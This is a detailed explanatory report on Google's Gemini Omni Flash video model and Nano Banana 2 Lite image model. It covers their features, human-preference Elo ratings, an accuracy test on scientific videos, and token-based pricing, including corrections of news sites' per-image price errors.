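When it extends a clip, the model uses up to the last ten seconds as context. Earlier models used only the final second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. If a man walks out of the picture four seconds before the clip ends, a model that uses only the final second has no information about what he looked like, so it would have to invent his appearance if he came back.

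Ten seconds is still much less than 40, so someone who appears only at the start of a long sequence will be outside the context by the third extension. Google suggests including reference images when extending a video, which would help here. Developers can also use reference images to introduce a new character.

Extension has some other rules that affect how a developer would use it:

- The model can add footage only at the end of a clip, not at the beginning or in the middle.
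- It alters some of the last frames of the original to make the join smooth, so a company that needs its original footage unchanged should keep a separate copy.
- Times in the prompt count from the start of the new footage. "After 2s" means 12 seconds into the finished video if the original lasted ten.
- Characters can speak new lines when the original clip came from Omni Flash. If a developer uploads a video of someone talking, the model cannot add more dialogue.

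According to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*, Omni Flash still could not generate long videos in one pass, even with extension. Each request produced at most ten seconds, and someone had to write or approve a prompt for the next part. A mistake in the second part would also become context for the third.

Version 1.1 could also generate the footage between two pictures. Google's example uses a green forest at sunrise as the first picture and a snowy forest under the stars as the last, with a prompt for a smooth transition. Sending the same picture as both the first and last makes a loop, which is useful for a web page background.

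Developers could now use up to three video clips as references, each up to three seconds long. Google demonstrated this with videos of three dancers and pictures of a dog, an octopus and a bear. The prompt gave each animal one of the dances and put all three in the same room. The model ignores any sound in a reference video, so the music could not come from the dance clips.

The guide is more cautious about such combinations than the demonstration. It allows three reference clips but lists "referencing or reasoning across multiple videos" as unsupported and warns of worse results. Perhaps each clip can safely supply one character, while a request that depends on comparing clips is likely to fail. A developer planning something like the animal dance should test it first.

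The purpose of an uploaded video was also ambiguous, because a user might want to edit the video or only use it as a reference. According to Artlist's *Gemini Omni 1.1* (2026), this could make the results unpredictable. On 30 September Artlist began letting users select the video's role. Developers who call the API directly can specify the role with Google's tags.

### Native resolution and upscaling

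Version 1.1 added three resolutions, but the model generates only one of them directly. Omni Flash's native resolution, the size at which it creates the picture, is 360p or 720p. Google makes the 1080p and 4K versions by upscaling, or enlarging the finished frames and estimating the pixels in between.

At the usual widescreen dimensions, a 720p frame has about 0.9 million pixels, a 1080p frame has 2.1 million and a 4K frame has 8.3 million. A 4K frame upscaled from 720p has nine times as many pixels as the original, so the software has to estimate most of what the viewer sees. Good upscaling produces sharp edges and plausible textures such as leaves or fur, but it cannot recover information that was never there. If the lettering on a distant sign is an unreadable smudge at 720p, upscaling might give it cleaner edges but cannot reveal what the sign was supposed to say.

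A 4K video from Omni Flash will therefore fit a large screen, but it may not show as much real detail as 4K footage from a camera. Google has not said which upscaling method it uses.

The new 360p setting is for drafts. Each frame has a quarter as many pixels as at 720p, and Google says generation is up to 60% faster and costs about a third as much. The speed figure comes from system throughput, the amount of video Google's servers can produce in a given time, so a user's wait may not shrink by the same proportion. One of Google's demonstration apps makes three or four drafts that differ in one respect and shows them side by side.

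In August, a developer who had chosen a draft had to request the video again at a higher resolution, and the new video could differ from the draft. Version 1.2 can upscale the existing clip as a separate task, from 360p to 720p or 1080p, or from 720p to 1080p or 4K. It also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in generation, so that a developer can reproduce a result.

### Version 1.2

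Google released version 1.2 on 5 November. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced native 15-second generation and editing, stronger consistency and lower prices. Google Cloud's release notes confirm the 15-second limit for edits and for videos made from text, images or references. Extensions and videos generated between two given frames are still limited to ten seconds.

"Native" here means the model makes all 15 seconds in one request, without joining two clips. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that users can choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15. The extra time suits advertisements, which often last 15 seconds.

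eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reported that Google called the original ten-second limit a deliberate choice rather than a technical limit of the model. The later increase is consistent with that, but it came with a new version of the model, so it does not prove that the May version could have made longer clips.

Single clips can now be longer, but the maximum total length of an extended video has fallen from 40 seconds in version 1.1 to 30, according to Google's notice to developers, reproduced by Releasebot. A developer can reach the limit with a 15-second clip and two extensions instead of a ten-second clip and three. Fewer joins leave fewer points where the characters might change, but developers now have to make a 40-second scene as separate videos and edit them together.

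This also affected developers who did not want to upgrade, because Google said in the same notice that it would automatically route requests for version 1.1 to version 1.2 from 3 December. Old code would keep working in most cases, but a program that built 40-second videos would exceed the new limit. The same prompts would also produce different videos, so developers who had carefully tuned a prompt for version 1.1 would need to check it again.

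In the notice, Google also promises better consistency of characters and subjects "across up to 6 reference images". The improvement it describes is in how faithfully the model reproduces the images, not how many it accepts. Google Cloud accepted ten per prompt in June, and the August guide already had an example with six. For edits and extensions of an existing video, Google Cloud accepts at most two reference images.

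Developers had been able to edit videos turn by turn since June, although Oberoi presents this as another step forward from version 1.1. The changes were in clip length and, according to Google, in how well the model preserved the parts that users wanted to keep. Google also says that speech sounds more natural and matches the speakers' lips better.

Version 1.2 suited large customers better than the June preview. Google doubled the number of requests paying developers could make in a given time, and Google Cloud offered provisioned throughput, the reserved capacity it had promised in June. At first, only Google AI Ultra subscribers could make 15-second videos in the Gemini app, while the video editor Google Vids offered them at no extra cost.

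### Faults that remain

The model card lists three weaknesses: keeping everything consistent through a series of edits, showing complex motion, and rendering text accurately. Google has worked mainly on consistency since then. It promises "less visual drift or morphing" in version 1.2. Drift is a gradual change in something that should stay the same, such as the pattern on a dress. Google is describing its own product and doesn't promise to eliminate drift, so a company that sells the dress would still have to check every clip.

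Complex motion is difficult because many things have to stay correct from frame to frame. When two dancers cross in front of each other, the model has to keep track of whose arms are whose, even while some are hidden. Longer clips leave more time for mistakes. Google's prompts for version 1.1 include dancers, fast camera moves and a full circle around a frozen figure, but Google selected these examples, so they do not show how often the model fails.

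Google's model card calls perfectly accurate text a challenge, but its August guide says the model renders text in a way that is "correct and readable". The guide may reflect a later improvement. It still advises developers to spell out the words they want on background signs, which would be sensible for any text that viewers are likely to read.

Developers also still cannot supply their own audio. A musician who wants a video for a finished song can describe its rhythm in the prompt, generate the video, and add the recording afterwards in an editing program. Because the model generates the video without the recording, this method is unlikely to work if the singer's lips have to match the words.

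## How human raters scored the images and videos

Google tested both models by asking people to compare their output with that of rival models. Two outside organisations, Arena and Artificial Analysis, run similar comparisons. Visitors to Arena's public website vote between results from anonymous models, while Artificial Analysis, the company that supplied Google's latency data, recruits a panel of voters. All three organisations turn people's preferences into scores.

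Raters mostly preferred Nano Banana 2 Lite to the first Nano Banana. The Lite model came close to Nano Banana 2 at generating images but fell well behind it at image editing. Gemini Omni Flash took first place on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard in June 2026, and version 1.2 was first at the start of December.

### How side-by-side ratings work

A rater sees two models' results for the same prompt and picks the better one. In an editing test, both models start from the same picture and instruction. Tastes differ, so the organisers collect thousands of votes and use them to calculate an Elo score for each model. The physicist Arpad Elo devised this scoring method to rank chess players.

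The gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, d is zero, 10^0 is 1, and the expected share is one half. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
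| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

For example, on general pictures made from text, Google gives the Lite model 1,055 points and gives OpenAI's GPT Image 2 1,122 points. For the Lite model, d is −67, so −d/400 is 0.1675. Ten to that power is about 1.47, and 1/(1 + 1.47) is about 0.40, so raters should prefer the Lite model's picture about 40% of the time. Google does not state which scale it uses, so this percentage and the others below for Google's tests assume the usual one.

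Each of those two scores has a 6-point margin of error. If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, the gap is 67 points, plus or minus about 8, and the expected share is between 39% and 42%. When the ranges of two scores overlap, the order of the models may be due to chance.

A score is useful mainly for comparing models on the same leaderboard. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predictions of which model raters will prefer, so each organisation has to choose where its scale sits. Artificial Analysis does this by fixing one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000. When Nano Banana 2 came out in February, it had 1,264 points on the company's text-to-image leaderboard, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had 1,268. By late September, both scores had fallen by well over 100 points, and Nano Banana 2 was slightly ahead,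 with 1,124 to GPT Image 1.5's 1,105.

The same applies to Google's own model cards. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) gave the first Nano Banana 913 points for general editing. The June card for the Lite model compared the first Nano Banana with a different set of rivals and gave it 893.

### Google's ratings of Nano Banana 2 Lite

Google DeepMind compared the Lite model with eight others in 13 categories, three for making pictures from text and ten for editing. It tested the Lite model once with thinking and once without. The table leaves out four rivals: Grok Imagine Image Pro, Flux 2 Pro, Seedream v5 Lite and Hunyuan v3.

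| Category | Lite, no thinking | Lite, thinking | Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From text** | | | | | | |
| General | 1,055 ± 6 | 1,059 ± 7 | 929 ± 6 | 1,080 ± 6 | 1,018 ± 5 | 1,122 ± 6 |
| Visual design | 1,027 ± 8 | 1,047 ± 9 | 919 ± 9 | 1,066 ± 9 | 1,009 ± 7 | 1,150 ± 12 |
| Social media trends | 1,056 ± 16 | 1,030 ± 13 | 924 ± 12 | 1,050 ± 14 | 1,040 ± 12 | 1,113 ± 19 |
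| **Editing** | | | | | | |
| General | 954 ± 9 | 983 ± 9 | 893 ± 8 | 1,062 ± 8 | 1,054 ± 7 | 1,122 ± 12 |
| Objects and surroundings | 993 ± 8 | 996 ± 9 | 978 ± 9 | 1,041 ± 7 | 1,059 ± 9 | 1,069 ± 14 |
| Characters | 1,018 ± 5 | 1,026 ± 6 | 924 ± 5 | 1,044 ± 6 | 1,049 ± 6 | 1,054 ± 8 |
| Change of style | 953 ± 8 | 972 ± 8 | 880 ± 10 | 1,046 ± 9 | 1,054 ± 7 | 1,030 ± 7 |
| Up to 5 input images | 974 ± 9 | 980 ± 8 | 907 ± 8 | 1,045 ± 8 | 1,044 ± 7 | 1,121 ± 10 |
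| Social media trends | 968 ± 15 | 996 ± 13 | 1,009 ± 11 | 1,036 ± 12 | 1,025 ± 11 | 1,120 ± 20 |
| Text | 968 ± 10 | 961 ± 10 | 823 ± 11 | 1,107 ± 10 | 1,076 ± 8 | 1,178 ± 16 |
| Up to 5 characters | 1,034 ± 9 | 1,020 ± 8 | 802 ± 10 | 1,103 ± 8 | 1,135 ± 10 | 1,122 ± 11 |
| Doodles | 985 ± 7 | 990 ± 7 | 959 ± 8 | 1,080 ± 8 | 1,043 ± 7 | 1,098 ± 13 |
| Up to 14 products | 1,024 ± 9 | 1,029 ± 8 | 940 ± 8 | 1,084 ± 10 | 1,098 ± 9 | 1,122 ± 14 |

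In a doodle edit, the user draws on the picture to show what to change.

#### Is it better than the first Nano Banana?

The table supports Google's claim of better quality for most work. Even without thinking, the Lite model is ahead by more than the margins of error in 11 of the 13 categories. Its 126-point lead on general pictures from text means raters should prefer it about two times in three.

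The largest improvement is in edits that combine up to five characters, where the 232-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 79%. This is a little surprising because Google's developer guide allots no character reference images to the Lite model.

The two models score almost the same on edits to objects and surroundings. On edits for social media trends, the older model scores 41 points higher than the Lite model with thinking off, so raters should choose the Lite model's edit only about 44% of the time. With thinking on, the gap narrows to 13 points and the margins of error overlap.

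That exception matters because such trends helped make the first Nano Banana popular. The 41-point drop is fairly noticeable, although Google says it tested popular uses of the earlier models to make sure the new one showed no "noticeable regressions". A developer whose app turns users' photographs into the latest trend has reason to compare the two models on real requests before switching.

#### How close is it to Nano Banana 2?

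For general pictures from text, the Lite model without thinking trails Nano Banana 2 by 25 points, so it would be expected to get 46% of the votes between the two. It scores higher than Nano Banana Pro for general pictures and visual design. Someone who only wants new pictures at 1K gives up little by choosing the cheaper Lite model.

In editing, however, the Lite model trails Nano Banana 2 in all ten categories. The largest gap, 139 points, is in changing text within a picture. If both models change the prices on a photographed menu, raters should prefer the Lite model's version only about 31% of the time. The gap is 108 points for general edits, 95 for doodles, 93 for changes of style and only 26 for edits to a single character.

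The product row applies to the furniture shop that wants its lamp and armchair in one room. The Lite model trails by 60 points there, so raters should prefer its picture about 41% of the time. Zhang of Manus AI told Google that the Lite model's quality came close to that of Nano Banana 2. This fairly describes the results for new pictures but is too generous for most edits.

Some other rivals also edit better than the Lite model. Grok Imagine Image Pro leads it by 92 points in text editing. Hunyuan v3 scored lowest of any model at making general pictures from text (804) but highest at changing a picture's style (1,067). For a developer with one specific job, the score in the closest category is therefore a better starting point than any overall rank.

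#### Where thinking helps

Thinking raises the Lite model's score by more than the margins of error in three categories: general editing (29 points), visual design (20) and style changes (19). It also adds 28 points for social media edits, but there the two error ranges just touch.

These gains are modest. A 29-point lead means that about 54% of the time, raters would pick the version made with thinking, which the user has to wait longer for.

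For general pictures from text, the difference is only 4 points. Thinking does not help with text editing either, perhaps because drawing letters accurately is a different problem from planning where to put them. Scores are lower with thinking in three categories, but the margins all overlap, so thinking does not clearly make pictures worse in any of them.

#### The "Low" label on OpenAI's model

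Google labels the OpenAI entry "GPT 2 Response API Low". This almost certainly refers to GPT Image 2 at its low quality setting, which developers can request through OpenAI's Responses API. OpenAI offers low, medium and high settings. At the low setting, the model uses fewer tokens per image, which makes it faster and cheaper but can reduce detail.

Google does not explain the choice. The low setting is a reasonable match for a model that Google sells on speed and price, but the table therefore does not compare Google's models with OpenAI's best work. Even so, OpenAI's model had the highest score in 11 of the 13 categories and beat the Lite model in all 13.

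The Lite model trailed GPT Image 2 by 67 points in Google's test (with GPT Image 2 at its low setting), by 136 on Arena at launch (medium setting), and by 77 on Artificial Analysis (high setting). The gap was largest at the medium setting, not the high one, so the choice of voters and prompts seems to matter at least as much as the setting.

#### What Google left out

The card lists several tests without giving their results. Google asked people to compare conversations in which a user edits a picture over several turns, and calculated how often each model won. It also tested how well the model writes text in different languages and used software to grade factual accuracy. The results for repeated edits would have been especially useful, because Google's documentation is inconsistent about how well the Lite model handles them.

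Google also chose the prompts, and the card does not give the number of prompts or raters. Outside votes are therefore a useful check.

### Outside votes on the images

Artificial Analysis takes most of its votes from people it recruits through Prolific, a service that finds paid participants for studies. It also counts votes that the public cast on its site before 2026. Voters do not know which model made which picture. The table gives the late September 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and *Image Editing Leaderboard*.

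| Model | Pictures from text | Rank of 165 | Editing | Rank of 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1,195 ± 9 | 1 | 1,181 ± 8 | 1 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,124 ± 8 | 6 | 1,108 ± 8 | 8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,100 ± 8 | 11 | 1,099 ± 8 | 13 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 1,094 ± 8 | 13 | 1,043 ± 9 | 25 |
| Nano Banana | 986 ± 9 | 54 | 986 ± 9 | 49 |

These votes closely match Google's. The Lite model scored 108 points higher than the first Nano Banana for pictures from text and 57 points higher for editing, which supports Google's claim of better quality with a different group of voters. It scored 30 points lower than Nano Banana 2 for pictures from text and 65 points lower for editing, the same pattern Google found.

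The company's boards have no separate category for social media trends, the one editing category in which the older model won, so readers cannot use them to check that result.

On Arena, visitors write their own prompts. At launch, Nano Banana 2 Lite ranked fifth for text-to-image generation with 1,250 points, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*. Nano Banana Pro had 1,245, effectively a tie, and GPT Image 2 led with 1,386.

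The model did not stay in fifth place, mainly because competitors kept releasing new ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new image models from Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba, xAI and Microsoft in July and August, and two from OpenAI in September. On 10 August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a model that had entered the leaderboard in second place, ahead of all of Google's.

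By November the Lite model was outside the top 15 on three of Arena's more specialised image boards:

- On a text-to-image board for one category of prompts, Arena (2026) had Nano Banana 2.1 in eighth place on 21 November with 1,305 points and Nano Banana 2 in twelfth with 1,259. The model in fifteenth place had 1,242, so the Lite model had no more than that.
- On the board for art prompts, Arena had Nano Banana 2.1 in thirteenth place on 29 November. No other Google model was in the top 15.
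- On the board for edits that use several images, Arena had Nano Banana 2.1 in sixth place on 16 November and Nano Banana 2 in tenth.

OpenAI's models held the top places on all three boards. These results predate Nano Banana 3.

Even with its launch score of 1,250, the Lite model would have ranked fifteenth on the first of those boards, so its lower rank does not mean that it got worse.

### Google's tests of Gemini Omni Flash

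Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card of 19 May, gave no test results. The company promised to share them when developers got access to the model, and listed five areas: text to video, image to video and reference to video (all with audio), video editing, and image generation.

Google kept most of that promise. It published three comparisons in which people judged videos from Omni Flash and its rivals, with these results according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*:

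| Test | Material | Result for Omni Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Video editing | 504 examples | First for overall preference and for following instructions |
| MovieGenBench | 1,003 text prompts published by Meta | First for overall preference and for following instructions |
| VBench I2V | 355 pairs of an image and a text prompt | Tied for first with Grok-Imagine-Video and Kling |

VBench is an academic benchmark for video models, and "I2V" stands for image to video. It was designed for automatic scoring, but Google had people score the videos instead.

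Google DeepMind's product page also describes the results for reference-to-video as "exceptional". Image generation is the only remaining area for which neither account mentions a result, which makes sense because Omni Flash produces only video so far. The two reported measures, overall preference and instruction following, do not isolate sound quality, even though the May card had promised evaluations of video with audio.

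The tie on VBench may be partly due to the test's small size. If one person judged each of the 355 pairs once, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five percentage points, so a real preference of 52% to 48% would look like a tie. For the larger test, with 1,003 prompts, the margin would be about three points.

The VBench result is the most relevant of the three for a developer who wants to animate a picture from Nano Banana 2 Lite. It is also the one where Omni Flash had no clear lead.

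### Arena's votes on the videos

Arena added Omni Flash to its text-to-video board in June, almost three weeks before developers got access. Agentpedia, a website about developer tools, recorded Omni Flash's score as 1,527 ± 14 from 2,649 votes on a board dated 10 June. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was second with 1,466 ± 8 from 34,319 votes. Arena marked Omni Flash's score as preliminary because it had so few votes.

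The 61-point lead in the early votes implied that people would choose Omni Flash over Seedance 2.0 about 59% of the time. By 1 December, the original Omni Flash had fallen to 1,511 and Seedance 2.0 had risen to 1,480, which halved the lead to 31 points and reduced the expected share to about 54%.

Version 1.2 currently leads. The table gives scores from Arena (2026) on 1 December, when the leaderboard had 51 models and almost a million votes. The last column applies the Elo formula to the score gaps.

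| Rank | Model | Score | Expected share for Omni 1.2 Flash against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,541 | – |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,514 | 54% |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash (original) | 1,511 | 54% |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | 1,505 | 55% |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,487 | 58% |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,487 | 58% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,480 | 59% |
| 15 | Veo 3.1 | 1,364 | 73% |

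Google's three versions hold the first three places, but a person comparing version 1.2 with Kling 4.0 would choose Kling's video almost half the time. The gap between version 1.2 and Google's own Veo 3.1 is much larger.

Version 1.1 is only 3 points ahead of the original, which is unsurprising because someone who types a prompt and votes on a single clip would not notice its main additions, such as extension. Version 1.2 gained 27 points, which suggests that its clips look or sound better to voters, although the longer maximum length may also have helped.

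Omni Flash did slightly less well at editing. At launch it was second on Arena's video-editing board with 1,347 points, behind Seedance 2.0 with 1,377. This differs from Google's own test, in which Omni Flash came first, but the 30-point gap is small and Omni Flash had only joined the board that day. In August, Arena added Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0 to the board. Arena's changelog up to 26 October lists no later version of Omni Flash on it, so the June ranking is weak evidence of how version 1.2 compares with current rivals at editing.

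### Accuracy, reliability and speed

People who vote on a video usually judge how it looks. If a clip shows a heart pumping blood the wrong way, most of them won't know, and the better-looking clip will probably win.

K-Dense's *Benchmarking Google's Omni Flash for Scientific Video* tested the model on 35 cases in subjects such as biology, physics, medicine and geology. K-Dense, a company with early access to the model, wrote the cases and made one attempt at each. One case deliberately asked for 1080p, which the model did not support, and failed, leaving 34 clips.

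K-Dense gave the model 5 out of 5 for visual quality and the same for following the requested style and composition. For accuracy, the results were much worse:

- 16 clips were reliable, with at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy.
- 4 clips were mixed, with 3 out of 5.
- 14 clips had serious scientific errors.

In one clip, identical DNA bases were bonded to each other, although each base in DNA pairs with a different one. In another, oxygen-rich blood appeared on the wrong side of the heart. A third showed a cell reading its genetic code in groups of four letters instead of three. Short labels were usually legible, but dense labels and equations were often nonsense.

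The reviewers missed some of the errors at first. A clip of a dividing cell initially scored 5 out of 5. K-Dense then had a panel of AI reviewers check each clip against a list of facts and try to prove it wrong, and the score fell to 2 because the chromosomes had not separated properly. A human reviewer who watched the full videos found more mistakes. If reviewers looking for errors can miss them, casual voters will probably miss more.

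K-Dense tested no rivals, so its results do not show that Omni Flash is less accurate than other video models. It had only one human reviewer and tested an early version without sound. The test also measured first attempts, and a user who revised the prompt or made several clips would probably do better. Academic researchers do not seem to have published a comparable test of Omni Flash or Nano Banana 2 Lite. The best evidence on the image model's accuracy is therefore Google's own warning to check infographics and other pictures of data.

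Elo scores also don't show how much a model's results vary. Suppose one model always makes a decent product picture, while another makes a superb one nine times out of ten and gives the customer a third arm the tenth time. The second model could easily score higher, and a person who can discard the bad picture might prefer it too. But a shop that makes 8,000 pictures overnight would get about 800 flawed ones, so it would be better off with the first model.

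The boards have their own sources of error. In May, Arena found that when it turned some ordinary chats into comparisons, a new way of collecting votes, visitors tended to favour the model on the left. It corrected for this on its boards for text, vision, search and documents. Its changelog lists no such correction for images or video, perhaps because the problem did not affect them. In October, Arena began counting image votes from sessions with AI agents, so the mix of prompts behind the image scores has changed since the Lite model's launch.

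Finally, the scores leave out speed and price, which puts the Lite model at a disadvantage. A voter compares two finished pictures, and the Elo formula doesn't include whether one took four seconds and the other eight. In K-Dense's test, Omni Flash took an average of 39 seconds to generate a clip, and most clips were eight to ten seconds long. Google gave no generation time at launch, so this figure is useful to anyone planning an app.

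## What an image and a second of video cost

A 1K image from Nano Banana 2 Lite costs developers 3.36 cents. A second of 720p video from Gemini Omni Flash cost about 10 cents in June 2026, and version 1.2 lowered that to about 7 cents in November. The Lite model's price hasn't changed, but Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, which voters rate higher and which costs the same per 1K image.

### How Google turns tokens into a price

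Google sets its prices per million tokens. In its price list for the Gemini API, Google counts a 1K picture from the Lite model as 1,120 output tokens and charges $30 per million of them:

1,120 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $0.0336

Google rounded the price per image to $0.034 in its launch announcement. Developers also pay $0.25 per million tokens for the text and images they send, and $1.50 per million thinking tokens. A 200-token prompt costs $0.00005, so the image itself makes up nearly all of the bill.

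Google offers no free tier for the Lite model in the API. Developers can halve every rate with batch processing, in which they submit many requests together and collect the results later. This lowers the price of an image to $0.0168, but developers no longer get the four-second response.

### The "per thousand images" error

Several news sites misread "1K" as a number of images. The Next Web's *Google releases Nano Banana 2 Lite* put the price at under four cents per thousand images. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite* (2026) and TweakTown's *Google expands its AI image generation lineup with Nano Banana 2 Lite* both put it at $0.034 per 1,000 images. A thousand images actually cost $33.60, about a thousand times as much.

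TechSpot made the same mistake but later corrected it, explaining that the price is for one image at 1K resolution and giving the exact standard and batch prices.

A shop that wanted pictures of 8,000 products would have budgeted 27 cents based on the mistaken price, but they would actually cost $268.80, or $134.40 with batch processing. eWeek called the model one of the cheapest options on the market in the same sentence where it gave the wrong price, so that comparison is unreliable.

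Readers could have caught the mistake in The Next Web's image price by comparing it with the video price. The site correctly reported that a second of video costs ten cents, but at the image price it gave, ten cents would have bought almost 3,000 images.

### The Lite model beside Google's other image models

The table uses token prices from Google's price list and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, as of August and late November 2026. The last column covers both the model's thinking and any text it writes.

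| Model | 1K image | 1K image in batch | Each input image | 1,000 tokens of text or thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | $0.0336 | $0.0168 | $0.0003 | $0.0015 |
| Nano Banana | $0.0387 | $0.0194 | $0.0004 | $0.0025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.0672 | $0.0336 | $0.0006 | $0.0030 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | $0.0336 | $0.0168 | $0.0017 | $0.0075 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $0.1344 | $0.0672 | $0.0011 | $0.0120 |
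| Imagen 4 Fast | $0.0200 | – | – | – |
| Imagen 4 | $0.0400 | – | – | – |

An image from the Lite model costs only 13% less than one from the first Nano Banana. Google charges $30 per million image tokens for both, but counts a Lite image as 1,120 tokens and an image from the older model as 1,290.

A 1K image from the Lite model costs half as much as one from the larger Nano Banana 2 and a quarter as much as one from Nano Banana Pro. But Google charges the same for a 2K Pro image as for a 1K one, and a 2K image has four times as many pixels. A developer who needs 2K images therefore pays no more per pixel with Pro than with the Lite model at 1K.

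Nano Banana 2 costs the same with batch processing as the Lite model does at the standard rate, so a business that can wait for its images could use the better editor at no extra cost. Running the faster Lite model in batch would halve the price.

Developers with impatient users might instead pay Google's Priority rate, which puts their requests ahead of others. At this rate, Google Cloud charges $54 per million image tokens for the Lite model, or about $0.060 per picture, which is close to the standard price of Nano Banana 2.

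Google calls the Lite model the most cost-efficient in the Nano Banana family. Imagen 4 Fast was cheaper, at two cents an image, but it only makes images from text, and Google was about to retire it.

A 13% saving on the previous budget model is too small to shift unit economics, meaning the cost and revenue of each item. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* describes cheap, fast generation inside apps as such a shift. If unit economics did shift, it was mostly because of the shorter wait and the better pictures.

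### Input images and thinking

Sending a picture to the Lite model costs only $0.00028, for 1,120 tokens. Including the maximum of 14 reference images adds $0.0039 to a request, or about 12% of the price of the finished picture.

Thinking is harder to budget for because the number of tokens varies between requests. At the Lite model's rate, however, 22,400 thinking tokens would cost only as much as the image itself. The high thinking level is therefore more likely to affect an app's speed than its budget.

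The number of tokens billed can also differ from the number in the price list. In a post on Google's developer forum, *I am confused on pricing for Nano Banana Pro*, a developer reported 1,850 to 2,000 output tokens for 1K pictures that should have used 1,120. The response listed some thinking tokens separately.

How much the extra tokens cost depends on their type. If Google billed all 2,000 tokens at the image rate, the picture would have cost $0.24 instead of $0.134. If the extra tokens were text, they would have added only about a cent. This was one developer using a preview of Pro, so it does not show that Lite has the same problem. It is still worth comparing the token counts from a small test with the price list before starting a large job.

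### What remains of the Lite model's price advantage

In June, the Lite model cost half as much per picture as Nano Banana 2, Google's general-purpose image model. A 1K picture from the next version of that model, Nano Banana 2.1, costs $0.0336, the same as one from Lite. Google charges $30 per million image tokens for 2.1 and counts a 1K picture as 1,120 tokens.

Nano Banana 2.1 can also make larger pictures, at about $0.05 for 2K and $0.113 for 4K. The 2K price is half that of Nano Banana 2. The 4K price is only a quarter lower, because Google now counts a 4K picture as 3,780 tokens instead of 2,520.

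The Lite model is still cheaper for everything except the finished picture. Nano Banana 2.1 costs six times as much for input and five times as much for thinking. Suppose the furniture shop sends photographs of its lamp and armchair, and each model uses 1,000 tokens of thinking:

| | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Nano Banana 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 1K picture | $0.0336 | $0.0336 |
| Two input images | $0.0006 | $0.0034 |
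| 1,000 tokens of thinking | $0.0015 | $0.0075 |
| Total | $0.0357 | $0.0445 |

In this example, 2.1 costs about 25% more, or an extra $70 for 8,000 pictures. The gap grows with more reference images or longer thinking, and almost disappears with a short text prompt and little thinking.

Nano Banana 3, which Alessio and Segaran announced on 8 December, reportedly also costs $30 per million image output tokens. If Google counts its 1K images as 1,120 tokens too, the output for each one costs the same $0.0336. The total would again depend on the rates for input and thinking.

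Price is no longer much of a reason to choose the Lite model over Google's newer ones for generating simple images from text. Its speed is a better reason, as is its lower input price for jobs that use many reference images.

### What a second of video costs

Google bills video by the token as well. A second of 720p video from Omni Flash counts as 5,792 output tokens, and the price at launch was $17.50 per million:

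5,792 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.101

A ten-second clip cost $1.01, about as much as 30 images from the Lite model. The Decoder noted at launch that the rounded price of $0.10 per second matched that of Veo 3.1 Fast.

Version 1.1 added other resolutions in August at the same token price. Version 1.2 lowered the price in November to $12 per million tokens, a 31% cut that Google described as 30%. The table gives the price per second of video with sound.

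| Resolution | Omni Flash 1.1 | Omni Flash 1.2 | Veo 3.1 Lite | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | $0.034 | $0.023 | – | – | – |
| 720p | $0.101 | $0.070 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 1080p | $0.152 | $0.104 | $0.08 | $0.12 | $0.40 |
| 4K | $0.304 | $0.209 | – | $0.30 | $0.60 |

After the cut, Omni Flash cost less than Veo 3.1 Fast at every resolution both models offer. A 15-second clip at 720p, the new maximum length, costs $1.04, three cents more than ten seconds did in June. According to the notice that Releasebot reproduces, the lower price also applies to developers who stayed on version 1.1, and their requests go to version 1.2 from 3 December.

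Veo 3.1 Lite is still cheaper than Omni Flash. Google Cloud also charges less for Veo video without sound, and a silent 720p clip from Veo 3.1 Lite costs $0.03 per second. Omni Flash has no separate price for silent video, so developers save nothing by asking for no music or speech.

### Drafts and upscaling

A second of 360p video counts as 1,931 tokens, a third of the number at 720p. Google's claim that drafts cost a third as much is based on this ratio. A ten-second draft costs 23 cents in version 1.2, down from 34 cents in version 1.1.

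Version 1.2 can also upscale a finished draft, for which Google charges by the second of video:

| Upscaling | Tokens per second | Price per second in version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 360p to 720p | 2,896 | $0.035 |
| 360p to 1080p | 5,792 | $0.070 |
| 720p to 1080p | 2,896 | $0.035 |
| 720p or 1080p to 4K | 11,584 | $0.139 |

Suppose a developer wants to choose from four ten-second clips. In version 1.2, four drafts cost $0.93 and upscaling the best one to 720p costs $0.35, for a total of $1.27. Making all four at 720p would cost $2.78. In version 1.1, the four drafts cost $1.35 and generating the best one again at 720p cost another $1.01.

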